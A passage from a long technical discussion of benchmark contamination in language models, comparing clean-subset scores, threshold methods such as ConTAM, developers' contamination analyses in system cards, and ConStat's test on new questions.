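1. Choose a matching rule and search the training data for each test question.
2. Separate the questions the rule marks from the rest, which form the clean subset.
3. Work out the model's score on the whole benchmark and on the clean subset.
4. Publish both scores and the contamination rate.
5. Subtract the clean score from the full score.

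Singh and colleagues call the result of step 5 the estimated performance gain. If it is close to zero, people usually conclude that contamination did no harm. If it is well above zero, they suspect that the full score is inflated.

### What three developers found

OpenAI had to use this method for GPT-3 because a bug had left test questions in the training data. In a quarter of the benchmarks, its strict matching rule marked more than half the questions as possibly contaminated. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives results for 42 tests, and on 27 of them the clean score was within about 1% of the full score. OpenAI still needed a threshold, but for the gap between the two scores instead of the contamination rate. It took a clean score more than 1% or 2% below the full score as a sign that the model might have memorized answers.

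OpenAI marked two of GPT-3's results with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical tasks, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean subset. On Winograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored about 2.5 points lower. A manual check found 132 of the Winograd questions in the training data, though in a different format. OpenAI also dropped five benchmarks because the training data contained nearly all of their text, which left no usable clean subset.

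Google published full and clean scores for PaLM on ten benchmarks. Singh and colleagues tabulated the results and reported contamination rates from 20% to 85%. For the smallest PaLM model, the full score ranged from 0.6 points below the clean score to 4.4 points above it, and for the largest, from 5.8 points below to 3.5 points above.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams designed for people, scored each exam with and without the questions its contamination search had marked, and reported the lower score. This reduced the text-only model's grade in AP World History, an American school exam, from 5 to 4. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, removing the marked questions (39% of the multiple-choice section) raised GPT-4 from about the 88th percentile to the 97th, so OpenAI reported the score that included them. Three exams had no clean score because the search had marked between 79%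 and 100% of their questions.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* concludes that contamination had very little effect on the exam results, since most changes were small and scores rose about as often as they fell. OpenAI disclosed less about the standard benchmarks, giving clean scores for only two of the seven. One was HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The search marked 25% of its questions, and the score fell from 67.0% to 65.6% without them.

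Meta tried to make the comparison more rigorous for Llama 2 by scoring four overlapping groups of questions: "clean" (under 20% overlap), "not clean" (20% or more), "not dirty" (under 80%) and "dirty" (80% or more). Meta reasoned that if exposure had raised the score, the model should do worse than average on the clean questions and better than average on the dirty ones. It counted a benchmark as affected only if all four scores differed from the average by more than two standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

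Only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU met this test for both the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. MMLU as a whole met it for the larger model, but the full score was only 0.9 points above the clean score.

The table gives some of the published results. The Llama 2 rows are for the 70-billion-parameter model and use the 20% threshold.

| Model and benchmark | Share marked | Score on marked questions | Score on clean questions | Full score | Full minus clean |
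|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, PIQA | 29% | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3, Winograd | 60% | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, DROP | 93% | 37.0 | 29.5 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4, LSAT multiple choice | 39% | 64.1 | 83.6 | 76.0 | −7.6 |
| Llama 2, HellaSwag | 26% | 89.5 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2, MMLU humanities | 15% | 82.7 | 62.2 | 65.3 | 3.1 |

### What the difference measures

The full score is a weighted average of the scores on the two groups of questions. If *r* is the contamination rate, *M* the accuracy on the marked questions and *C* the accuracy on the clean ones, then:

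full score − clean score = *r* × (*M* − *C*)

On PIQA, for example, the rule marked 28.6% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on those than on the rest. Multiplying the two gives the 3.0 points in the table.

Inflation is something else, because the exposure gain compares the marked questions with *themselves*, as the model would have answered them unseen. The published difference compares them with other questions. If *U* is the accuracy the model would have had on the marked questions without exposure, then:

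full score − clean score = inflation + *r* × (*U* − *C*)

The last term is zero only if the two groups are equally hard for the model. Here are three cases with a contamination rate of 30%.

| | Marked questions, if unseen | Marked questions, as scored | Clean questions | Full score | Full minus clean | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard, exposure helps | 60 | 80 | 60 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
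| Marked questions easier, exposure does nothing | 80 | 80 | 60 | 66 | 6 | 0 |
| Marked questions harder, exposure helps | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 6 |

In each of the top two cases, a developer would publish a full score of 66 and a clean-question score of 60, although the full score is inflated by 6 points in one and accurate in the other. In the bottom case, the developer would publish 60 for both scores, and most people would conclude that contamination had no effect, even though the model's true score is 54.

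Real benchmarks show differences in difficulty at least this large. On one anagram test, GPT-3 got 76% of the marked questions right and 37% of the clean ones. When OpenAI looked at the matches on its word-scrambling tests, it found mostly palindromes, such as "kayak", and trivial cases, which were easy whether or not the model had seen them. The 7-point difference on DROP can't come from memorized answers either, since only the passages were in the training data.

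Differences in the other direction are more worrying because they can hide inflation. GPT-4 did almost 20 points worse on the marked LSAT questions than on the clean ones. Exposure is unlikely to have caused that, so the marked questions were probably harder. Suppose GPT-4 would have got only 50% of them right without exposure, instead of the 64% it did get. Its true score would then be about 70.5%, and both of the scores OpenAI calculated, 76.0% and 83.6%, would be too high. Reporting the lower of the two therefore doesn't guarantee a score free of inflation.

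Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated questions that were online with their answers from those that were online without them. In one set of results, the largest Llama 2 chat model got 63% of the clean questions right, 50% of those online without answers, and 64% of those online with answers. These figures aren't enough to determine how much exposure to answers helped. Comparing the first and last suggests it made almost no difference, but if the two groups of online questions were equally hard, it added about 14 points.

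### Attempts to allow for difficulty

OpenAI acknowledged in 2020 that memorization might inflate GPT-3's results while an easier clean subset cancelled the effect out, but thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero. This argument is weaker for 12 of the 27 tests with almost no difference, because the rule had marked fewer than 10% of their questions. If a rule marks 2% of a benchmark, even a 40-point advantage on those questions changes the score by less than a point. The other 15 tests are better evidence, since the rule had marked 14% to 86% of their questions.

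OpenAI's better argument came from comparing GPT-3 with a model 25 times smaller, which had less capacity to memorize. The smaller model showed a similar drop on PIQA, so OpenAI suspected that the marked questions were just easier. Because it couldn't prove this, it kept the asterisk.

Meta saw much the same pattern on HellaSwag but drew the opposite conclusion. The difference between the full and clean scores was 2.5 points for the larger Llama 2 model and 2.8 for one a tenth of its size. *Llama 2* attributes these differences to contamination and says that the larger model appeared to benefit more. Measured in points, that was true of MMLU humanities (3.1 against 2.1) but not of HellaSwag. The HellaSwag results don't rule out memorization, because the larger model had less room to improve and the smaller one may also have memorized some questions.

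Meta's four groups don't solve the problem. If a model scores below its average on the clean questions, it must score above it on the rest, so the four groups amount to two comparisons. Both would also suggest contamination if the marked questions were easier. The standard errors show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show what caused it. For example, some of MMLU's humanities questions come from school history exams and quote long historical documents. Those documents are online, so the questions can be marked even if nobody has posted them. If the model finds these questions easier than the ones on professional law, it would score better on the marked group without having seen any of the questions.

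Retraining gives a more direct answer. *DataComp-LM* also reports a noticeable difference on HellaSwag, but its model scored no lower after retraining without the matching text. For that model, the difference seems to have come from easier questions, although some reworded copies may have survived the removal.

Comparing scores on the same question with and without exposure avoids the difficulty problem. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026, not the Singh cited above) wrote new programming tasks and trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half, so that every task was tested on one copy that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. This method requires control over the training and a fresh set of questions, so it can't measure how much of a released model's MMLU score came from exposure.

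### Missed matches and small clean subsets

Even if the groups are equally hard, the comparison depends on the clean subset containing no questions the model has seen. Suppose a model has seen 30% of a benchmark and gets 80% of those questions right, compared with 60% of the others. Its full score is 66%, so the inflation is 6 points. If the matching rule finds only half of the exposed questions, the other half end up in the clean subset and raise its score to about 63.5%. The difference shrinks to about 2.5 points, and the developer misses more than half of the inflation. If the rule found none of the exposed questions, the difference would be zero.

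Singh and colleagues think missed matches are one reason developers have reported such small effects. They searched the training data of the largest Llama 1 model for text from PIQA. When they looked for matching runs of 10 tokens, 33.8% of the questions had some match, and the biggest difference they found between the full and clean scores was around 4 points. With runs of 8 tokens, 67.9% had a match and the difference was larger. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that trying enough matching rules could turn up one that just picks out easy questions.

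False alarms do less harm. If the rule flags some questions the model has never seen, the clean subset shrinks but stays clean, so its score is still right on average as long as the removed questions are as hard as the remaining ones. This is a good reason to use a strict rule like GPT-3's here, even though it would be a bad basis for a fixed limit on the contamination rate.

However, there may be hardly any clean questions left to score. GPT-3's rule left only 38 of the 7,353 questions in QuAC. The model scored 54.1 on those and 44.3 on the full benchmark. That difference of almost 10 points means very little, because the margin of error for 38 questions marked right or wrong would be about 16 points either way. DROP had 638 clean questions, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for its 7-point difference. But they were only 7% of the benchmark, and OpenAI thought they were probably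 a slightly different mix of questions from the full set.

### An unchanged score on brain scans

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, from October 2026, uses a brain-scan audit to show how an unchanged score can mislead. The audit mainly covers a popular collection of scans for training software to recognise tumours, in which 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training images.

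The researchers trained nine types of image classifier, three times each, and scored them with and without the 460 duplicate images. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each diagnosis. Removing the duplicates raised balanced accuracy by 0.9 points on average. The best classifier scored 95.0% with and without them, and the weakest improved by 3.3 points. Anyone who checked the benchmark this way would have concluded that the duplicates were harmless and kept using it.

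The duplicates may well have been harmless, but the benchmark had two other faults that removing them didn't fix. First, many test images showed a different slice of a brain that also appeared in the training images. The researchers could trace 201 test images to their original source, and for 95.5% of those, the training images included another slice from the same patient. Second, scans with and without tumours came from different sources, so a classifier could learn to recognise the source. A simple program that used only file details, such as dimensions and compression settings, could tell tumour from no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 98.9% for the best image classifier.

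The equivalent for a language model would be a benchmark where exact copies of the questions don't affect the score, but reworded questions or clues in the answer options still raise it. A clean-subset comparison tests only for contamination that the matching rule can find.

The researchers also tried to find out whether the duplicated images were easier than the rest. Like OpenAI with its smaller model, they wanted a control that couldn't have memorized the images, so they used two image models, one biomedical and one general-purpose, that hadn't trained on any of the collections. The biomedical model did 3.5 points better on the duplicated images than on the rest, and the general-purpose one did 10.1 points worse. Because the two controls gave opposite results, the researchers reported that the method had failed. OpenAI's comparison on PIQA calls for caution for the same reason, since models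 that have memorized nothing can still differ in which questions are hard for them.

### Whether to publish both scores anyway

Defenders of disclosure can accept all of this and still prefer two imperfect scores to a verdict. The objections to OpenAI's and Meta's conclusions rely almost entirely on figures the companies published themselves. If they had only declared each benchmark valid or invalid, nobody could have checked their reasoning. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's result on BIG-bench, so outsiders can't work out whether exposure to the benchmark mattered.

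The published figures also give an upper limit on the inflation, even if the two groups aren't equally hard. The limit assumes that the model would have done no better than guessing on the marked questions if it hadn't seen them. HellaSwag offers four options, so guessing would get 25%. GPT-3's rule marked 1.5% of the questions and the model got 86.2% of those right, so exposure could have added at most 0.9 points. That is too little to matter for most purposes, provided the search didn't miss much. PIQA has two options, and the same calculation gives a limit of 11.4 points. The true figure is probably far lower, but the limit is high enough to justify the asterisk on the PIQA score.

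Clean scores are less useful for comparing models. Each developer searches its own training data, so two models' clean scores may cover different questions. Developers could fix this by publishing which questions they marked as contaminated. Anyone could then compare the models on the questions that were clean for both.

Disclosure also helps only if people read the figures correctly, and even specialists have misread them. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023), a paper about evaluating contaminated models, gives GPT-3 "dirty rates" of 89.9% on PIQA and 100% on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Those figures are GPT-3's accuracies on the marked questions, and the contamination rates were 29% and 3%. The paper also puts the contamination of MMLU in Llama 2's data at 94.4%, but that is the average overlap within the dirty group, which made up only 11% of the benchmark. An overview table by Singh and colleagues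 seems to repeat the PIQA mistake, since it gives a contamination range of 89–93% for DROP and PIQA together.

Developers' explanations of these scores are not always reliable. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper says that a much better clean score may mean the filter removed easier questions, but the filter would have to remove harder questions to raise the score. In the GPT-4 report, the caption to the exam results defines "degradation" as the clean score minus the score on contaminated questions. By that definition, the LSAT figure would be 19.5 points, but the table gives 10.01%, which is the percentage change from the full score to the clean one.

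## Judging each dataset by the measured effect

Publishing two scores leaves readers to decide whether contamination has made a score invalid. Some researchers and developers think they can decide this themselves, but only for one model on one benchmark at a time. They measure how much contamination changed the score, and if it changed little, they keep the score, however many of the questions the model had seen.

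Singh and colleagues defend this position most fully. They argue that contamination hardly matters for interpreting a score if it has no effect on performance. Their procedure, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), applies this idea by using the measured effect to decide which questions count as contaminated.

### How ConTAM chooses a threshold

Most developers fix the item threshold in advance. ConTAM tries a range of thresholds and, at each one, calculates the estimated performance gain (the full score minus the clean score). It assumes that a good threshold separates the questions that gave the model an undue advantage from those that didn't.

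Taking the threshold with the largest gain would reward noise, because a very loose threshold leaves few clean questions and their average could land almost anywhere. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the gain by its standard error:

z = estimated performance gain / (σ / √N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the full benchmark, and N is the number of clean questions. The chosen threshold is the one with the highest z.

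Suppose a model gets 60% on a benchmark of 2,000 questions, which makes σ about 49 points.

| Item threshold | Questions marked | Clean questions | Clean score | Estimated gain | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 200 | 53 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 40% | 1,200 | 55 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Strict | 10% | 1,800 | 58 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

ConTAM would choose the middle threshold and report a contamination rate of 40% and a gain of 5 points. The loose threshold gives a larger gain, but that gain is based on only 200 questions.

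Singh and colleagues used this procedure to compare four ways of scoring how contaminated a question is. N-gram match is PaLM's measure, and token extend is Llama 2's. Token match works like PaLM's but counts the question's tokens instead of its n-grams. Longest match, which they added, counts only the longest matching run.

They applied all four methods to 13 benchmarks and seven models. The models were the four sizes of Llama 1, Meta's first Llama model, and three from Pythia, an open family trained on a public corpus called the Pile. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant gain under each method.

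| Benchmark | What it tests | N-gram match | Token match | Token extend | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | difficult reasoning tasks | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| HumanEval | programming | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| MMLU | academic subjects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
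| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MBPP | short programming problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Natural Questions | factual questions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| COPA | cause and effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIQA | social situations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DM Contest | competitive programming | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 37 | 36 | 33 | 54 |

Longest match did best by a wide margin, and no other method found anything on GSM8K, MBPP or MATH. Mathematics problems are full of stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the", and the other methods add together matches on these phrases from unrelated pages. Token extend had the highest average z, 7.7 against 6.3 for longest match, but only because it missed the weaker cases that would have lowered its average.

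COPA and SIQA are the best evidence for judging datasets by the measured effect of contamination. The methods flagged up to about half of the questions in each as contaminated, yet no model showed a meaningful gain. A limit of 2%, or even 20%, would have invalidated scores that contamination doesn't seem to have affected.

Singh and colleagues estimated that contamination raised the biggest Llama 1 model's score by 25 points on Big Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and 10 or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The largest Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points on the benchmarks where they gained at all. On nearly every benchmark, as with PIQA, searching only for matching runs longer than 8 tokens missed questions that seemed to have helped the model, and so did ignoring text that occurred only once in the training data. Allowing a few mismatched tokens made almost no difference, because it barely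 changed the ranking of questions from most to least contaminated.

### Low thresholds, different for each model

The thresholds ConTAM chose are far below the ones developers had been using. For the Llama 1 models, the best threshold was 8% or 9% of the question on MMLU, about 10% on HumanEval and about 25% on HellaSwag. In a 100-token question, a single matching run of eight tokens is enough to reach 8%. The Tülu 3 team used a threshold of 50%, and Meta called a question "dirty" only at 80% or above.

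Such a short match may not amount to contamination. One GSM8K problem asks how many wheels will be left after someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match was "cars and 73 motorcycles", apparently from a text with 84 cars, and it made up 11.5% of the question. Singh and colleagues think the match is probably real, and the phrase is odd enough to suggest that the training data contained a variant of the problem. Only the two larger of the four Llama 1 models solved the GSM8K problem, but larger models are also better at arithmetic. Singh and colleagues accept that single cases are hard to settle, and they rely on averages over groups of questions.

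They recommend choosing the threshold separately for each model and each benchmark. On GSM8K, for example, larger models appeared to benefit from short matches that looked like false alarms for smaller ones. The best threshold varied more between benchmarks, typically by 0.1, than between models on the same benchmark, typically by 0.02.

### Limits of the procedure

ConTAM's estimate is still a full score minus a clean score, so easy questions can look like memorized ones. Choosing the threshold where the effect stands out most also tends to exaggerate it. Even if contamination had no effect, some threshold would probably show a small gain by chance, and the procedure would select that threshold.

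The method is also circular. It treats a match as genuine only if it comes with a gain, so it can't identify cases where a model saw the questions and didn't benefit. With the loosest settings, the methods could mark up to about 90% of some mathematics and programming benchmarks as present in Pythia's training data, yet Pythia showed no significant gain. ConTAM counts all of those matches as false alarms, but Singh and colleagues point out that Pythia may have seen the questions and lacked the capacity to memorize them.

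ConTAM also has no rule for when to reject a score, so someone still has to decide whether a gain of, say, 5 points is too much. Singh and colleagues advise developers to publish the share of questions marked as contaminated, the estimated gain and the thresholds they chose.

### Similar rates, different gains in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a version of this approach for its next generation of models. Meta scored each question by the share of its tokens that appeared in 8-grams found in the training data. For each benchmark, it then chose the threshold that showed the largest significant performance gain across three model sizes.

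The table pairs benchmarks with similar contamination rates, using results for the largest model (405 billion parameters). The last column divides the gain by the rate, which gives the difference between the model's accuracy on marked and clean questions.

| Benchmark | Questions marked | Estimated gain (points) | Marked minus clean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 55% | 8.1 | 15 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 0.8 | 2 |
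| OpenBookQA | 21% | 2.6 | 12 |
| CommonSenseQA | 30% | 0.6 | 2 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 95% | 41.0 | 43 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 3.9 | 4 |

PIQA and Natural Questions have almost the same contamination rate, but the estimated gain on PIQA is ten times larger. OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, are an even better argument against a fixed percentage. A 25% limit would keep the OpenBookQA score, despite an estimated gain of 2.6 points, and reject the CommonSenseQA score, where the gain is 0.6 points.

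Some of these estimates are hard to believe, though. The 41 points on Big-Bench Hard come from comparing the whole benchmark with the 5% of questions that Meta's rule left unmarked. If those questions came mostly from the hardest tasks, the difference could be large even without memorization. On WorldSense, a set of artificial reasoning problems, the rule marked 73% of the questions, and the estimated gain ranged from −3.1 points for the smallest model to 3.9 for the largest.

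Meta reports contamination rates of 1% for MATH and 0% for SQuAD, a reading test, but explains that low thresholds marked a large share of both benchmarks as contaminated and showed no performance gain. A reader can't tell from the table whether the questions were absent from the training data or were present and did not raise scores.

Six benchmarks have no figures: DROP, RACE (another reading test), HumanEval, MBPP, MMLU and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Meta says that on the last four, its method marked so much of the data as contaminated, even at higher thresholds, that it couldn't get a good estimate of the effect. It still published scores on those four, including some of the most widely quoted results for any model.

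A different matching method might have filled some of these gaps. Meta's method was most similar to token match, which found a significant gain on MMLU for only three of the seven models that Singh and colleagues studied, while longest match found one for all seven. The missing figures could have been important, since the estimated gains for the largest Llama 1 model were at least 10 points on MMLU and 18 on HumanEval.

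### Anthropic's decisions on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further than Meta and used the estimated effect of contamination to decide which scores to publish. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, discusses contamination in SWE-bench, CharXiv Reasoning and MMMU-Pro. Anthropic kept the SWE-bench and CharXiv scores and left out MMMU-Pro.

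**SWE-bench.** Anthropic tried to remove test material from the training data but still saw signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual (which covers nine programming languages). On one problem, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions in the reference fix.

To measure the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every attempted solution with the reference fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorized. Anthropic told the model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged an attempt by any model under comparison, Anthropic removed the problem for all of them.

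Anthropic recalculated the scores at a 


range of cut-offs for the auditor's probability instead of choosing one, going from keeping every problem to keeping almost none. A cut-off of 0.7, which Anthropic considers deliberately strict, removed 8–15% of the problems in each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
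|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

As Anthropic put flagged problems back, the older models' pass rates fell and Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorized some of the harder problems, but concluded that memorization doesn't explain the improvement. It added that the model had made similar gains on private tests that weren't in any training data.

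This is better evidence for the lead than for the score. OpenAI, which had dropped SWE-bench Verified six weeks earlier, found serious faults in 82 of its 500 problems. A model that scores 93.9% must have passed at least 51 of those 82, even if it solved everything else. Some of those passes may have been good guesses rather than memorized fixes. But if both Anthropic models had memorized fixes, both scores could be too high while the lead stayed about right.

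**CharXiv Reasoning** consists of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic searched the training data for questions with distinctive answers and confirmed that the data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs. Almost any fixed limit on contamination would have excluded the benchmark.

Anthropic kept it because of an experiment with 100 altered questions. Its staff changed the question or the image so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, they might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that had only memorized the old answers should do worse on the altered questions. Mythos Preview did slightly better, as did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. *Section 6*, an outside summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and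 85.1% on the altered ones.

That's reassuring, but 100 questions are too few to detect a small effect. With two separate sets of that size, chance could shift the difference by about 10 points either way (somewhat less here, because the questions come in matched pairs). All three models also did better on the altered set, so it may have been a little easier, which would hide some inflation. An error of a few points would matter when comparing models with close scores, but not much when comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview led by 24.6 points on the full test without tools.

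**MMMU-Pro** is a test of university-level questions with images. Anthropic found a large fraction of the images in its training data, mostly from textbooks and homework sites. It could write altered versions of only the few questions based on charts and figures, and it thought that results on those would give a biased estimate for the rest. Anthropic left the score out because it couldn't estimate the effect of the contamination.

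Anthropic treated CharXiv and MMMU-Pro differently, even though its training data contained much of both, because it could write equivalent new questions only for CharXiv. Meta had also been unable to estimate the effect of contamination on its MMLU and HumanEval scores, but it published them. Anyone who judges scores by that effect needs a rule for when they can't measure it. Anthropic's is the safer one, because publishing such scores would reward developers for being unable to measure the effect.

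Anthropic didn't apply this approach everywhere. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, and Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, against 83.7% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the score with a warning that some answers had leaked onto the web and had probably entered the training data. To see how many the model might already know, it asked the questions without letting the model search or reason at length. The model got 24.0% right. Some of those answers came with long, genuine deductions, so Anthropic also counted only short responses and got 15.1%, which it considers a better upper limit on memorization. The model could presumably have found many of those answers by searching, so the true inflation is probably much lower. Still, the limit is almost five times the 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6.

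### Could a faulty detector produce the same curve?

A critic, kmdupr33, has challenged the SWE-bench analysis with *anthropic-error*, a short simulation program posted on GitHub. It creates 500 imaginary problems and gives each a random memorization probability between 0.05 and 0.9. The simulated Opus 4.6 solves about 80% of them, and the simulated Mythos Preview solves the same ones plus half of those that Opus fails. For these extra problems, the program raises the memorization probability by 0.1 to 0.65, capping it at 0.9.

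The simulated Mythos Preview therefore scores about 90%, and its entire 10-point lead comes from problems that look more suspicious. If Anthropic's method worked, the lead should shrink as the filter gets stricter. But in the program's chart, the lead stays between 9 and 10 points, much like the steady lead in Anthropic's chart.

Unlike Anthropic, the program removes problems from each model's test separately, using only that model's own probabilities. If it worked perfectly, it would remove all 50 of the extra problems from Mythos Preview's test, leaving 400 correct out of 450, or 89%. Those problems would stay in Opus's test as failures, so Opus would still have 400 out of 500, or 80%. Mythos Preview would still lead by 9 points after every memorized solution had been removed.

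Anthropic scored all the models on the same remaining problems. Doing that with the simulated data gives these average results:

| Cut-off | Problems left for both models | Lead with separate filters | Lead on the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 360 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 134 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

On the same problems, more than half of the simulated lead disappears at 0.7 and nearly all of it at 0.3. Anthropic's procedure would have exposed the memorization in this example, so this is not evidence against the procedure.

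The caption under Anthropic's chart may have added to the confusion. It describes keeping problems whose probability "according to any of the models" is at or below the cut-off. Read literally, that would keep a problem if its probability was low enough for even one model, and the simulated lead would then stay at 10 points throughout. The main text more clearly describes removing every problem flagged for any model.

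The broader worry behind the simulation is still reasonable. Suppose the detector can't recognise memorized solutions and gives every solution a random probability. A stricter filter then removes memorized and non-memorized solutions in equal proportion, and the lead stays at 10 points even when both models are tested on the same problems. Getting the same result at every cut-off therefore doesn't show that the detector works.

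Anthropic's detector evidently catches some contamination, since the lead narrowed. But because it compares code with the reference fix, it could miss cases where a model has memorized the programmers' approach but writes different code. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect and gives no error rate. It could estimate one by training a model on some of the fixes and counting how many of the resulting solutions the detector flags.

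### Developers judging their own scores

In all these cases the company that wanted a good score also decided whether the score was valid. Anthropic chose the auditor (one of its own models), the questions to alter and the benchmark to leave out. It published the SWE-bench curves but no list of the flagged problems, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. A developer could also drop a benchmark because its model did badly and blame contamination, and readers wouldn't know. There's no sign that Anthropic did this with MMMU-Pro, but readers can't check because it didn't publish the score.

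Outsiders can rarely do this analysis. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) looked at 30 models and found that only 9 had enough published information for others to judge the overlap between training data and tests. The developers of four had released their training data. For the other five, the developers had published only their methods and statistics, so readers had to trust the developers' search for overlap.

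Developers can also be wrong about their own data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test puzzles. The published scores came from a separate, semi-private set, so the mistake didn't invalidate them. But if they had come from the public test, readers of the first version would have had no reason to doubt them.

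Anthropic hasn't made its April analysis a regular part of its system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists results for SWE-bench and CharXiv but has no section on contamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no such section either, and it reports scores of 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2% on Pro and 89.5% on Multilingual without a memorization check. The only hint of the earlier findings is a change in how Anthropic describes SWE-bench Pro. In April it wrote that the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage", a few pages after reporting signs of memorization in it, and in July it changed "no" to "reduced".

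The July card deals with contamination differently, by adding newer tests. DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks that its developers wrote from scratch. ArxivMath takes its problems from recent mathematics papers, and Anthropic used only the 49 problems released in June 2026 because the model's knowledge ended in May.

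## Replacing the rate with a test on new questions

Anthropic kept its CharXiv score because its model did as well on altered questions as on the originals. Some researchers would make this kind of test the general rule and drop the contamination rate. They think a benchmark score is meant to predict how a model will do on questions it hasn't seen, so it should be checked with new questions rather than by measuring overlap. Under this rule, a score is valid if it carries over to equivalent new questions and invalid if it doesn't, regardless of how much of the benchmark was in the training data or whether anyone found an overlap.

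Overlap between a benchmark and the training data does not always inflate a score, and a score can be inflated without it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports almost no inflation in the Llemma models, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. One of the most inflated models in the study, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, gave the GSM8K questions a fairly low probability, whereas a model that had memorized them would be expected to give them a high one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training leaked the correct reasoning steps without the questions. They add that developers can inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. Searching the training data for test questions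 would not detect either practice.

A test on new questions also doesn't require access to the training data. Anyone who can put questions to a model can run one.

### How ConStat works

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turned this idea into a statistical test. It redefines contamination as inflated performance that doesn't generalise, whatever caused it. This section uses "excess" for the quantity the test measures, to keep the two meanings of contamination apart.

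The first step is to choose a reference benchmark to compare with the original. It can be a reworded copy of the original questions, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. A model that fails on the reworded copy has memorized the wording. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this the worst case, and failure only on a different benchmark the mildest.

The reference benchmark may be harder or easier than the original, so the second step is to run a set of reference models on both. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random. They match the two sets of scores by rank. For example, if 60% is the median score on the reference benchmark, a model that scores 60% there is expected to get the median score on the original. A smooth curve through the matched scores gives an expected score on the original for any model.

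The excess is the actual score minus the expected one. In their illustration, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark, which gives it an expected score of 37% on the original. Its actual score is 72%, so the excess is 35 points.

Finally, they repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and the reference models to estimate how much the excess could vary by chance. This gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an excess at least this large if the model had no real excess.

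Mistral-7b, a small open model from the French company Mistral, scored 39.04% on GSM8K. From the model's results on new questions of the same kind, ConStat estimated that this was 8.25 points higher than expected, with a p-value of 0.15%, so the expected score was about 31%. Reworded questions wouldn't have revealed this excess, because none of the reference models, including Mistral-7b, showed a significant excess on those.

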